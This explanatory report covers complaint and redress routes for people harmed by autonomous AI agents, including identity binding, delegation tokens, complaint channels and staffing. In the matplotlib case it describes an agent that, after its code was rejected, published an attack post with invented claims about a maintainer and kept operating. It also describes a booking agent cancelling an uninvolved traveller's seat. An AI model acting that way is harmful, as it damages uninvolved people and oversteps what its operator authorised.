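# Complaint and redress for people harmed by autonomous AI agents

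## AI agents, the people they harm and what redress means

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in outside systems, over several steps, without a person approving each step. Companies and individuals use agents to book travel, answer refund requests, edit shared files, publish posts and pay bills. Some of these actions harm people, such as when an agent buys the wrong thing, refuses a valid claim or deletes a stranger's work. Redress means stopping the harm, correcting it or compensating the person harmed.

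Complaints departments, ombudsmen and courts have long provided redress, mostly on the assumption that a person made the decision and can explain it. An agent's action may have no such person behind it. The operator (the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its task and access) may learn of the action only from the complaint, and may be unable to explain why it happened.

### What makes a system an agent

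There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The common ground, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, is some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed a stricter test to choose 30 products to catalogue. A system had to work with little human oversight; pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions; have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as talk about them; and handle vague instructions across related tasks.

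Write access matters most for complaints because an agent that has it has already acted by the time anyone reads its summary, whereas a chatbot's bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it. Generality matters much less, since an agent that only processes refunds might fail the generality test and could still refuse a refund wrongly.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a single system and "agentic AI" as generally meaning several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over a longer period. For a harmed person, the difference mainly affects how many records somebody will have to search.

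IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself when and how to act. An agent that can only read a booking system cannot cancel a seat, however autonomous it is. If an agent can cancel seats but needs a person's approval each time, that person knows about each cancellation in advance and can answer questions about it later. Without the approval step, there are only records to consult.

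An AI agent is not a legal person, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical definition of an agent does not require it to be one. The paper cites two models of accountability from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh: tie every agent to a legally responsible human, or give agents legal personhood and assets that could pay a court judgment. Hadfield and Koh add that the registers and identity systems for agents are missing. In practice, a complaint about an agent therefore has to go to a person or an organisation. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority likewise tells businesses, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it.

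### The parties to a harmful action

Suppose a travel company offers a booking agent that runs on another company's model. An office manager asks the agent to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday. Her ticket is on the same booking as a colleague's, and the agent cancels the whole booking and buys a new seat only for the manager. She receives a message confirming her Thursday flight, but her colleague doesn't learn of the cancellation until arriving at the airport.

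Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, mention a cancellation like this one and observe that whoever authorised an agent is not always the one who needs a remedy. In the example, the manager is the delegating user, the person who asked an agent to act for her. The travel company is the operator. The company that makes the model is the developer, a term that also covers companies that make the agent software an operator uses. The airline is the service acted upon, which received a valid instruction from a logged-in account and carried it out. The colleague is an affected outsider, someone harmed by an agent he neither runs nor asked to act.

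These parties hold very unequal evidence. The manager has her conversation with the agent. The travel company may have a log of the agent's steps, and the airline has a time-stamped record of the cancellation. The developer may have nothing about this trip. The colleague has a booking reference that no longer works. Shi and DiFranzo list what someone in his position may need: the action that involved him, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a route to correction. The full log might expose the manager's private data, and he doesn't need it. But he needs to know that an agent was involved, and he may never find out. For 21 of the 30 products they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

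One party can fill several roles. Somebody who runs an agent on their own laptop is both operator and delegating user. A shop that uses an agent to answer refund requests is both the operator and the service acted upon. Its customer delegated nothing to the agent, but she has a contract with the shop and an address to write to. Other outsiders have neither, such as the volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib whom an agent attacked in a blog post after he rejected its code.

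An agent's user can also be another agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If the booking agent had passed the cancellation to the airline's AI agent, the colleague would have to deal with two operators, and each could blame the other.

### Three meanings of "the operator cannot explain"

An operator who cannot explain what an agent did may be describing any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

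The model's reasoning may be opaque. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied the chains of companies that supply models, data and tools for AI products in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. They note that even developers struggle to understand how deep-learning systems reach a result, and that explanation techniques can be unreliable or too expensive at scale. When several systems contribute to one output, it is unclear whether an explanation should cover all of them or only the last.

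A complaints department cannot solve that problem, but most complaints don't require it to. The airline can give the colleague a seat without anyone knowing what went on inside the model. He needs human review, meaning a fresh decision by a person who has the evidence and the authority to change the outcome, and who can give their own reasons. Complaints about the grounds for the decision itself are the hard exception. If an agent turns down applicants from one ethnic group, a new decision for one applicant doesn't show whether the agent discriminates, so somebody has to test it across many cases.

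Another problem arises when nobody kept a usable record. Going by public documentation, Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in 10 of the 30 products, and only summarised reasoning, without the tool calls, in another 6. Operators may well log more than they publish, but a log can still be useless in a dispute. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a tool history that shows a message was sent, but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. Similarly, a log entry that showed the colleague's cancellation but not the manager's instruction would not settle whether the manager asked for the cancellation.

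The remedy for future cases is to keep an action record, which is stored evidence of what the agent did, with what permission and on what inputs. It is too late to create one for a complaint that is already open, so the operator has to decide using evidence that other people hold, such as the airline's entry and the manager's messages. Where doubt remains, it is natural to resolve it in the colleague's favour, since he never had a chance to keep the record himself.

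Even when the log is complete and the error is plain, there may be nobody with the authority or knowledge to question the result. The employee who answers the email may be unable to reinstate a ticket, or may not know enough about ticketing to see the mistake. Supply chains make this worse. Hopkins and colleagues describe downstream firms that blame a change in the supplier's model, suppliers that blame how the customer integrated it, and harmed people who go from one support desk to the next. Staufer and colleagues see a related gap in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

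The remedy here is organisational. A named person needs the power to overturn the result, and the operator needs contracts that require its suppliers to answer questions. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, calls for human involvement in significant decisions that is "not tokenistic" and capable of real intervention. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary would not meet that standard, because the summary may have the same blind spot as the action, as Shi and DiFranzo warn.

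The three situations look alike from outside, and blaming an opaque model is the most comfortable excuse. Asking for the log of the action and the name of whoever could reverse it today usually shows which situation applies.

### What redress consists of

Hopkins and colleagues sort responses to harm into four kinds. Recourse halts the harm, and either the responsible party or the harmed party can carry it out. Repair corrects the harm, with the aim of returning the harmed party to their earlier state. Reparation compensates for the harm. Prevention mitigates a harm before it occurs.

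For the colleague, recourse would mean the airline holding his old seat while someone investigates. Repair would mean putting him back on the same flight. Reparation would mean paying for a replacement ticket and a night in a hotel. Prevention might be a rule that the agent must ask before making any cancellation that affects a traveller other than its user. That rule is worth having, but it would help only future travellers.

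These words have other meanings elsewhere. In machine-learning research, recourse often means the steps a person can take to reverse a decision about them, such as paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which classifies the outcomes of disputes over AI systems, uses "technical repair" for a patch to the system and "restitution" for undoing the decision. The two are easy to confuse in a reply to a complaint. An operator who writes "we have fixed the problem" may have fixed the agent while the colleague still has no seat. The classification also has a category for public statements without substantive action, and for no action at all.

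According to Hopkins and colleagues, whether redress happens depends on consensus and achievability. Consensus means that the necessary actors agree to the remedy, or that something effectively compels them to accept it. A remedy is achievable if it is physically, technically and legally possible.

Either condition can be met without the other. The evening before departure, the colleague's seat may still be empty, so repair is possible, but the airline insists that it followed a valid instruction and the travel company insists that the airline should have checked. Once the plane has left, both may agree that he deserved the seat, but they can offer only money. Delay therefore turns cases for repair into cases for reparation, and an operator that allows itself thirty days to answer rules out repair for many complainants.

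Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital case in which, for commercial reasons, the ability to fix a fault is separated from the incentive to fix it. A supplier updates its speech-to-text model, which becomes slightly worse at transcribing some medical terms from doctors with certain accents. A second company's model, which uses the resulting patient records to warn of sepsis, becomes less accurate. The hospital can stop using the sepsis model, but the harm continues if the replacement depends on the same transcripts. If one firm owns the whole chain, it has the technical control to repair the fault but little incentive to admit it or pay. Discounts and refunds are more likely among many small competing suppliers, but those suppliers may not know of each other, in which case nobody can trace the cause. The example is not evidence of how firms actually behave, but it gives a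 harmed person a reason to ask separately who can fix the problem and who is under any pressure to do so.

### Complaint, appeal, lawsuit and incident report

Shi and DiFranzo, drawing on Bovens, treat accountability as a procedure in which an actor answers to a forum that can question and judge the actor and require correction. A log may be evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. Four procedures matter for agents, and they differ in who can start them and what outcomes they can produce.

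| Route | Who starts it | Who receives it | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anyone harmed, whether delegating user or outsider | The operator; later perhaps an ombudsman, an independent body that investigates complaints, usually free of charge | A reasoned answer, and whatever redress the operator accepts or the outside body can secure |
| Appeal | The person whom a decision concerns | The organisation that decided, or a body above it | A new decision that confirms, changes or reverses the old one |
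| Lawsuit | A person with a legal claim and the means to pursue it | A court | A binding order, damages, and sometimes disclosure of evidence |
| Incident report | Often the operator or developer; under some schemes anyone who knows of the event | A regulator, an industry exchange or a public register | Investigation, warnings and changes that protect other people; normally no remedy for the person harmed |

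An appeal asks for a decision about someone to be reconsidered, so a customer can appeal when an agent refuses a refund. The colleague has no such decision to appeal, because he lost his seat as a side effect of a decision about the manager's flight. If the travel company's only channel is an appeal button inside the manager's account, he cannot use it. A complaint channel lets a harmed person report an act and get a reasoned answer, and it has to be open to people without an account. Published designs seldom include such a channel. Of the 63 public documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo audited, one clearly described a way to challenge an action.

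A complaint made directly to the operator is the cheapest route but also the weakest, because it depends on the operator's consent. A lawsuit can compel the operator to respond, but it would take time and money worth more than most plane tickets, and no court can put the colleague on a flight that has left. An incident report helps prevent future harm. Operators sometimes have a well-run process for incidents and none for complaints, so a harmed person's message ends up as a database entry that may be useful to the engineers but doesn't give the person the answer they are owed.

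## Finding who answers for an agent

An outsider harmed by an agent often cannot tell where to send a complaint. The colleague who lost his seat could at least start with the airline, but Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in February 2026, had only the agent's name.

### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a plotting library for the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. On the evening of Tuesday 10 February, an agent called "MJ Rathbun" began a long run of activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, and Shambaugh closed the proposal under the maintainers' rule that a human who understands the code must vouch for each contribution.

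Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that an agent, eight hours into its run, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, ego and insecurity. The agent had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and it presented invented details as fact. He published his own account on 12 February and asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked. The agent apologised, but its post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post.

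Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to the operator's account, as relayed by Shambaugh, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between several models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and recalled responding to the bad reception only with "you should act more professional". The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for the six days after the attack.

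Shambaugh gives 75 per cent odds that the agent wrote the post without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He puts the chance that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 per cent. To support the first explanation, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. Continuous activity shows that software was running, but the operator could still have sent instructions at any point, and nobody outside has the agent's full log. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could also easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

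These odds may matter for liability, but they matter less for finding someone to complain to, because in all three versions a person set things going and could have taken the post down.

### What he could ask for, and what he got

Three parties could have helped, and each held something different. GitHub was relevant in two ways because the agent's blog also had a GitHub address.

| Party | What he could ask for | What he got |
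|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stop the agent, remove and correct the post, disclose its model and instructions, give a name | An anonymous account, a copy of the agent's instructions and an apology he called half-hearted. The agent's GitHub account went quiet around the time he asked for a shutdown. No name |
| GitHub | Remove the post, suspend the account, keep the records, identify the account holder | He asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He reports no disclosure of the holder |
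| Model providers | Find the customer behind the requests and cut off access | Nothing. He did not know which models the agent used, and he mentions no request to a provider |

A request to the providers would have been difficult in any case. A provider might be able to search its logs for the text of the post, but only if its model had written that text. If the agent used a model running on the operator's own computer, there would be no provider to ask.

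Asking the agent did not help either. In one comment, which Shambaugh found confused, the agent wrote both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

Shambaugh found an easy way to test anyone who claimed to run the agent. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post it on one of the agent's accounts. This proves that the claimant controls the agent without revealing their name, but it doesn't confirm their story. Shambaugh still regards the operator's version of events as unverifiable.

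### Tying an agent to someone answerable

The general term for what was missing is *identity binding*, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to licence plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. MJ Rathbun's GitHub account was something like a plate, since it connected the code, the comments and the blog, but Shambaugh had no registry in which to look up the account.

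A dedicated identifier could be better than an account name, which works on only one site. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because they have different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It could link to information such as the deployer (the organisation that runs the system for users), past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates several others to make scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

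This works only if people can verify the IDs. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks. Someone can alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections address the first attack, and digital signatures address the second. Addressing the third requires a cryptographic link between the ID and the particular output.

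The case of MJ Rathbun shows a gap in any scheme where the model companies issue the IDs. The agent used several providers, so it would have had several IDs, none of them covering the whole agent. Chan and colleagues anticipate this problem, writing that a user who builds a system out of two instances run by deployers can evade the deployers' detection. Srinivasan (2026) sees a similar gap when a main agent splits a request among specialised agents from different companies, and argues that policymakers should require traceability before harms force courts to improvise. For complaints, the most useful ID would come from whoever runs the assembled agent.

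An identifier still leaves open on whose behalf the agent acted. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a signed credential for this. It builds on OAuth, the protocol that lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline itinerary, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is. The procedure has four steps:

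1. The user logs in to an identity provider.
2. The user registers the agent there. The agent's vendor could do this automatically when the user creates it.
3. The user signs a *delegation token*, which refers to both the user's identity and the agent's. It can limit what the agent may do, and it should set an expiry time or a means of revocation.
4. The agent presents the token to an outside service, which checks it before granting access.

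With such a token, the airline could have seen that an agent was acting for the office manager. If the token had covered only her seat, the airline's system could have blocked the cancellation of her colleague's seat.

An agent without its own identity often reuses its user's login, so the service cannot tell the two apart. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a fix from the OpenID Foundation, an "on-behalf-of" token that lists the user and the agent in separate fields. For agents that delegate to other agents, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, requires the service to validate the whole chain of delegation and forbids any agent from passing on more permission than it received.

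Delegation tokens identify the user, which limits their use for complaints. The colleague would learn the manager's name, but he needs the travel company's. A token meant to support complaints should therefore identify the operator as well as the user, or perhaps only the operator.

Signed web requests can show a website which company runs an agent. Websites often recognise automated visitors by a name that the visitor's software sends, but anyone can copy that name. Under a signing scheme, the company publishes a cryptographic key, and its software signs every request with a matching secret key, so the website can check where the request came from. The signature needn't identify the customer who set the task. Knowing the company is often enough, because it can stop the agent and look up the customer.

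All of these methods need someone to check that a real, reachable party is behind the key or login, and a register of operators could do that. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) carries the abstract of a law article on agents that have no identifiable developer or deployer. The article draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers to propose six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. Suspension may matter most to someone in Shambaugh's position, because it can help even when the agent's operator ignores every message.

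Registering operators would probably be easier than registering agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often already an ensemble of instances based on several models. An operator is a person or company that stays the same however many copies it runs.

The last method is disclosure on request. A platform or another trusted intermediary holds the operator's identity and reveals or uses it when someone shows good reason. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that internet providers already share information about their users in response to criminal investigations, but it leaves open who should be able to make such a request about an agent, and under what conditions. An intermediary can disclose only what it has collected, which may be no more than a throwaway email address.

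### What is in place in 2026

OAuth and OpenID Connect are widely used, and a service that requires a login can already attribute an agent's actions to an account. Some commercial products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, sign their requests. Instance IDs and user-signed delegation tokens are still mostly proposals. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that identity frameworks for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Registration is further behind, and the registers that Hadfield and Koh described as missing still seem to be missing.

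The main official effort in the United States is at NIST, the national standards institute. On 5 February 2026, five days before MJ Rathbun's run began, it released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its questions include how to identify agents within an enterprise and what metadata is essential. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would adapt existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, so that an organisation could trace an action to the agent and then to the human authority that delegated the permission. Comments closed on 2 April, and the paper drew over 600 formal responses. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) describes a conference session on 10 November about NIST's next steps.

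NIST has asked detailed questions and collected many answers, but it is still some way from a standard that a complainant could rely on. The focus on enterprises is also a limitation. A company that can trace its own agents can answer complaints better, so the colleague would benefit if the travel company adopted such a system. However, it would have done little for Shambaugh, who was dealing with a stranger's agent on a public site.

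### Privacy, evasion and forgery

People with no sympathy for MJ Rathbun's operator may still have reasons to support anonymity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage novel ideas. Someone might use an agent to publish evidence against an employer, for example. IDs can also expose people who have done nothing controversial. Chan and colleagues describe how timestamps and activity details could reveal a user, how an attacker could steal the database that links IDs to accounts, and how a government could force a deployer to hand it over. Websites could also track a long-lived agent by its ID, much as they track people with cookies.

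Better design can reduce some of these privacy risks. South and colleagues suggest *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that let the holder disclose only what a service needs. A credential could confirm that a verified person stands behind an agent without revealing who it is. AI Frontiers likewise argues that agent IDs should collect limited data, with clear rules on who can use it and for what purpose. These measures don't help if the issuer keeps a full record and that record leaks.

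Another objection is that the worst operators will not take part. OpenClaw runs on people's own machines, and Shambaugh notes that people can set up an agent on it without identifying themselves and that no central actor can shut these agents down. A duty on model companies alone would therefore miss cases like his.

This is a good argument against relying on the model companies, but a weaker one against identification in general. An agent that harms strangers usually does so through a service, and the service can set conditions for access. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account no matter how private its computer was. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could require IDs for consequential actions, such as large payments or phone calls, and slow down agents that have none. They advise against blocking those agents entirely, because people who run their own agents might then have to go through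 a large company. However, an agent can still pose as a human user, and tests for telling the two apart are getting less reliable. A platform that wants to prevent this has to verify its human users too, which raises the privacy objection again for more people.

Forgery harms complaints most directly, because it can send them to an innocent person. If an attacker attaches someone else's ID to an agent, a complaint against that person will look unusually well supported. Chan and colleagues warn that people falsely accused in this way may lack the expertise to show what went wrong, and conclude that an ID should not be the sole or conclusive evidence. Even a valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key, which could have been stolen or lent. Whoever handles the complaint should treat the ID as a reason to question the apparent operator, and ask for other evidence before deciding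 anything.

### A public name or a sealed one

If every agent on a platform must have a verified operator, the platform could publish the operator's name beside the agent's, or reveal it only to a court or a complaint body.

Under the public rule, Shambaugh could have written to the operator on the first day, without waiting for an official to decide whether his case was serious enough. Other projects could also have recognised the operator's next agent. But everyone else would have had the name too, while the story was spreading widely. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and demographic, and chose not to share them because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. Other complainants might not be so restrained. A public rule also makes forgery worse, because a false name does its damage before anyone has checked it.

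Keeping an operator's name sealed protects the operator and lets somebody check the evidence before the name is released, but it slows the process. A court order can take weeks or longer and usually costs money, while some readers were believing the attack on Shambaugh within days. A complaint body could be faster and cheaper, but only if it has the power to demand the name and staff who can respond quickly. It would also have to reject complaints invented to unmask a critic.

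Shambaugh wanted the operator to contact him, explain the agent's configuration and turn it off, and he offered anonymity in return. Most of this did not require the operator's name. A name becomes necessary when someone wants to sue or claim money, or when the operator doesn't respond. This is a reason to keep the name sealed and publish a contact address that reaches the operator, as long as the platform can suspend the agent if the operator doesn't answer within a day or two. If the operator still refuses to address the complaint, the complaint body can obtain the name and, where there is a legal claim, pass it to the complainant.

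Businesses don't need the same protection. A travel company that uses an agent to manage customers' bookings already trades under its own name, and has no obvious reason to hide that name from the people whose seats the agent cancels. The public rule is better for business operators, and it would let the colleague start his complaint from the cancellation notice.

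## Opening a complaint channel and staffing it

An operator's contact address is of little use unless someone reads the messages and has the time and authority to act on them. The operator has to decide who may complain, how they learn of the channel, what they must supply and how soon they get an answer. It also has to hire enough people, which is harder now that AI has made complaints easy to write.

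### Who may complain, and how they find out

The channel has to be open to people without an account, such as the colleague who lost his seat. Even official complaint systems can shut such people out. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to those companies. Under the procedure in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), a company can return a complaint if it cannot confirm a commercial relationship with the consumer. For a bank, this filters out misdirected complaints, but an operator that copied the rule would turn away almost everyone harmed who has no account.

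An operator should accept complaints from anyone affected by something its agent did. A booking reference, a transaction number or a link to a post is usually enough to start checking whether the agent was involved. A relative, an adviser or the person's own AI agent should be able to file the complaint if the harmed person has authorised it.

The notice has to appear where outsiders will see it. The colleague never opens the travel company's app, so a complaints page there won't reach him, but he might see a link in the airline's cancellation message. An agent that sends emails can include the link in its signature, and one that posts in public can include it on its profile. A page on the operator's website also helps, but only for people who already know which company to look up.

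### What to ask for, and how fast to act

The form can be short, but it needs to cover what happened, when, where the operator can see it, what the person wants done and when the harm will become irreversible. The operator shouldn't require complainants to prove that an AI was involved, since its own records are the best evidence of that. It needs proof of identity only when the remedy could hurt someone else, for example if an impostor could pose as the colleague to take over his seat.

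Separate fields are probably better than one large text box. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked at complaints filed in US federal courts by people without a lawyer, and compared those that a detector flagged as AI-written with others. Flagged free-form complaints had a median citation density 51 per cent higher than free-form complaints filed before AI tools became available. On standard forms, flagged complaints had fewer citations than the older ones. People who use forms may differ in other ways, but a form leaves less room for legal padding that somebody has to check.

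The CFPB gives companies 15 calendar days to respond to a complaint, or 60 if they send an interim explanation first. Companies met these deadlines for 99.6 per cent of the nearly six million complaints the CFPB forwarded in 2025. Two weeks may be reasonable for a disputed credit report, but it is too long for someone whose plane leaves tomorrow. Separate deadlines make sense for stopping the harm and for giving a full answer, with the first measured in hours. Staff can use the form's question about irreversibility to decide which complaints to open first.

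There are several ways to stop a harm while someone investigates:

- **Hold the effect.** The travel company asks the airline not to resell the seat, or a platform hides the disputed post.
- **Block one type of action.** The agent keeps working but can no longer cancel tickets for anyone except its user.
- **Pause the agent.** This prevents any further harm, but it also strands other customers halfway through a rebooking.

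Staff should need only a plausible complaint to hold the effect of an agent's action, because a mistaken hold usually does little harm. They should need better evidence to pause the agent itself, or a competitor could shut it down with a few invented complaints. Pausing is still the right response when the harm is severe or the operator can't tell what the agent will do next. In every case, a named employee should decide when the hold or pause ends, and staff should save the relevant logs as soon as the complaint arrives.

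### What the AI developers offer

The large AI developers take reports from the public, mainly about what their models write. In 2025 Anthropic had an email address for reports of harmful output. OpenAI had a form for reporting content, and another for people who wanted their personal data kept out of ChatGPT's answers. Google accepted legal removal requests for its Gemini assistant, and Microsoft had a form for reporting abuse of its online services. An outsider could in principle use any of these, but could usually hope at most that the company would remove the content or act against an account.

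All four companies also let users appeal the suspension of their accounts. These appeals don't help outsiders, and even users are unlikely to recover much money from the companies because the terms cap the companies' liability.

The colleague would probably achieve nothing by reporting to the model's developer, because the developer may have no record of his trip. A report is more likely to help when the developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent, because the company then has the logs and can stop the agent. However, a form that asks which piece of content is objectionable doesn't suit a complaint about a cancelled ticket, so a developer that sells agents should add a category for actions.

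### Rules on reaching a person

*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes what happened to Amy Pollick after hackers emptied her PayPal account. PayPal's automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. This happened four times. The system offered a route to a person that didn't work when she tried it, so an operator should regularly test its own route by trying to use it.

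New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules against such loops on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that they would apply to any company doing business in the city when technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication with a customer. The rules would also cover old-fashioned phone menus. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for the third and any later violation. The department scheduled a hearing for 19 November and has not set a start date.

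*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a city rule that would require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. If a business offers no way to reach a person, the city would presume that it is breaking the rule unless the business shows otherwise. The standard route to a person is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is free, the business could choose among seven alternatives, including a contact form and a callback with a stated time. Violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed.

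The proposal would also rule out reliance on a technology as a defence under every law and rule the department enforces. An operator could not escape responsibility by saying that its agent acted on its own.

One of the city's reasons is a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, which found that customers who used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58 per cent of the time, but billing disputes only 17 per cent. Disputes over money should therefore go to a person early, rather than after the chatbot has failed.

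The proposal would also require businesses to count, at least once a year, how many interactions the system resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had already used it in the previous 72 hours. Many businesses judge a bot by how many conversations never reach an employee, which counts customers who gave up as successes. With the count of repeat users, they could spot some of these false successes. Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, notes that the required logs would show whether a customer reached a person, but not whether that person corrected the charge. An operator can record that outcome as well.

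California's governor had signed a similar law three weeks before the city called its proposal the first of its kind in the country. Under that law, a large business must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment, and certain large businesses must also list contact information on their websites (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). According to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026), the law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer a customer service chatbot to people in the state. Scheduled callbacks must come within one business day.

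Both sets of rules are for customers. The colleague could use them against a large airline, since he is its passenger, but probably not against the travel company. They wouldn't have helped Scott Shambaugh, who wasn't anyone's customer when an agent attacked him in a blog post. The rules also don't ensure that the person who answers can reverse anything. From January, Colorado will go further by giving people a right to review by a trained person who can overturn the result. But that right will apply only to consequential decisions about matters such as credit, housing or employment, which, as Elliott points out, don't include a hacked PayPal account.

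In the UK, some outsiders can use the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets people complain directly to an organisation they believe has broken data protection law in handling their personal data. Since June 2026, organisations have had to make complaining easy, for instance by providing an electronic form. They must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, take appropriate steps without undue delay and tell the person the outcome.

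People have this right even if they aren't customers. If the travel company is subject to UK law, the colleague could argue that its agent had no proper basis for changing his booking, which is personal data about him. He would be entitled to an outcome, though not necessarily to a seat or any money. The right doesn't cover harms that don't involve a breach of data protection law, such as an agent deleting a stranger's software. An operator that already has to run this channel could also use it to accept complaints about those harms, at little extra cost.

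### How many staff it takes

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's agent takes 1,000,000 actions a month and 0.5 per cent of them wrongly harm someone, a different person each time. If 5 per cent of those 5,000 people complain, the operator receives 250 justified complaints. Suppose it also receives 1,000 unfounded ones, and that its reviewers spend half an hour on each complaint and always decide correctly.

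The table compares this case with two others. In the first, there are five times as many unfounded complaints. In the second, the share of harmed people who complain also rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

| | Starting case | Five times the unfounded complaints | Same, and 20% of the harmed complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified complaints | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Unfounded complaints | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
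| Total | 1,250 | 5,250 | 6,000 |
| Share upheld | 20% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Harmed people reached | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Staff hours a month | 625 | 2,625 | 3,000 |
| Hours per upheld complaint | 2.5 | 10.5 | 3 |

If one employee can spend 125 hours a month on complaints, the starting case needs five people. With five times as many unfounded complaints, it needs 21, but they help the same number of harmed people. An operator that keeps only five employees has about seven minutes for each complaint. If it still spends half an hour on each, 4,000 complaints are left over after the first month. If the five employees take cases at random, they help about 60 harmed people that month, or 1.2 per cent of everyone harmed.

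The share of complaints upheld falls from 20 to 4.8 per cent although the agent does just as much harm as before. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the agent had improved or that most complainants are cranks. The number of upheld complaints per million actions is a better measure because unfounded complaints don't affect it, but it still leaves out the harmed people who never complain, 4,750 of them in the starting case. The only way to help them is to use each upheld complaint to look for similar cases. After the colleague's complaint, for example, the travel company should search for every other cancellation that affected a traveller who wasn't the agent's user.

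The last column matters because the tools that make unfounded complaints easier to file also help people with valid ones. The scenario in that column takes 375 more hours than the one in the middle column and reaches 750 more people. Nobody knows the true rates for agents, and outsiders may complain less than 5 per cent of the time because many never learn that an agent was involved.

### AI-written complaints and the CFPB

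A fivefold increase in complaints is plausible. In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) reports that complaints to the CFPB had risen fivefold by September 2026, and cites the researcher Chris Schmitz's explanation that AI helped ordinary people to file them.

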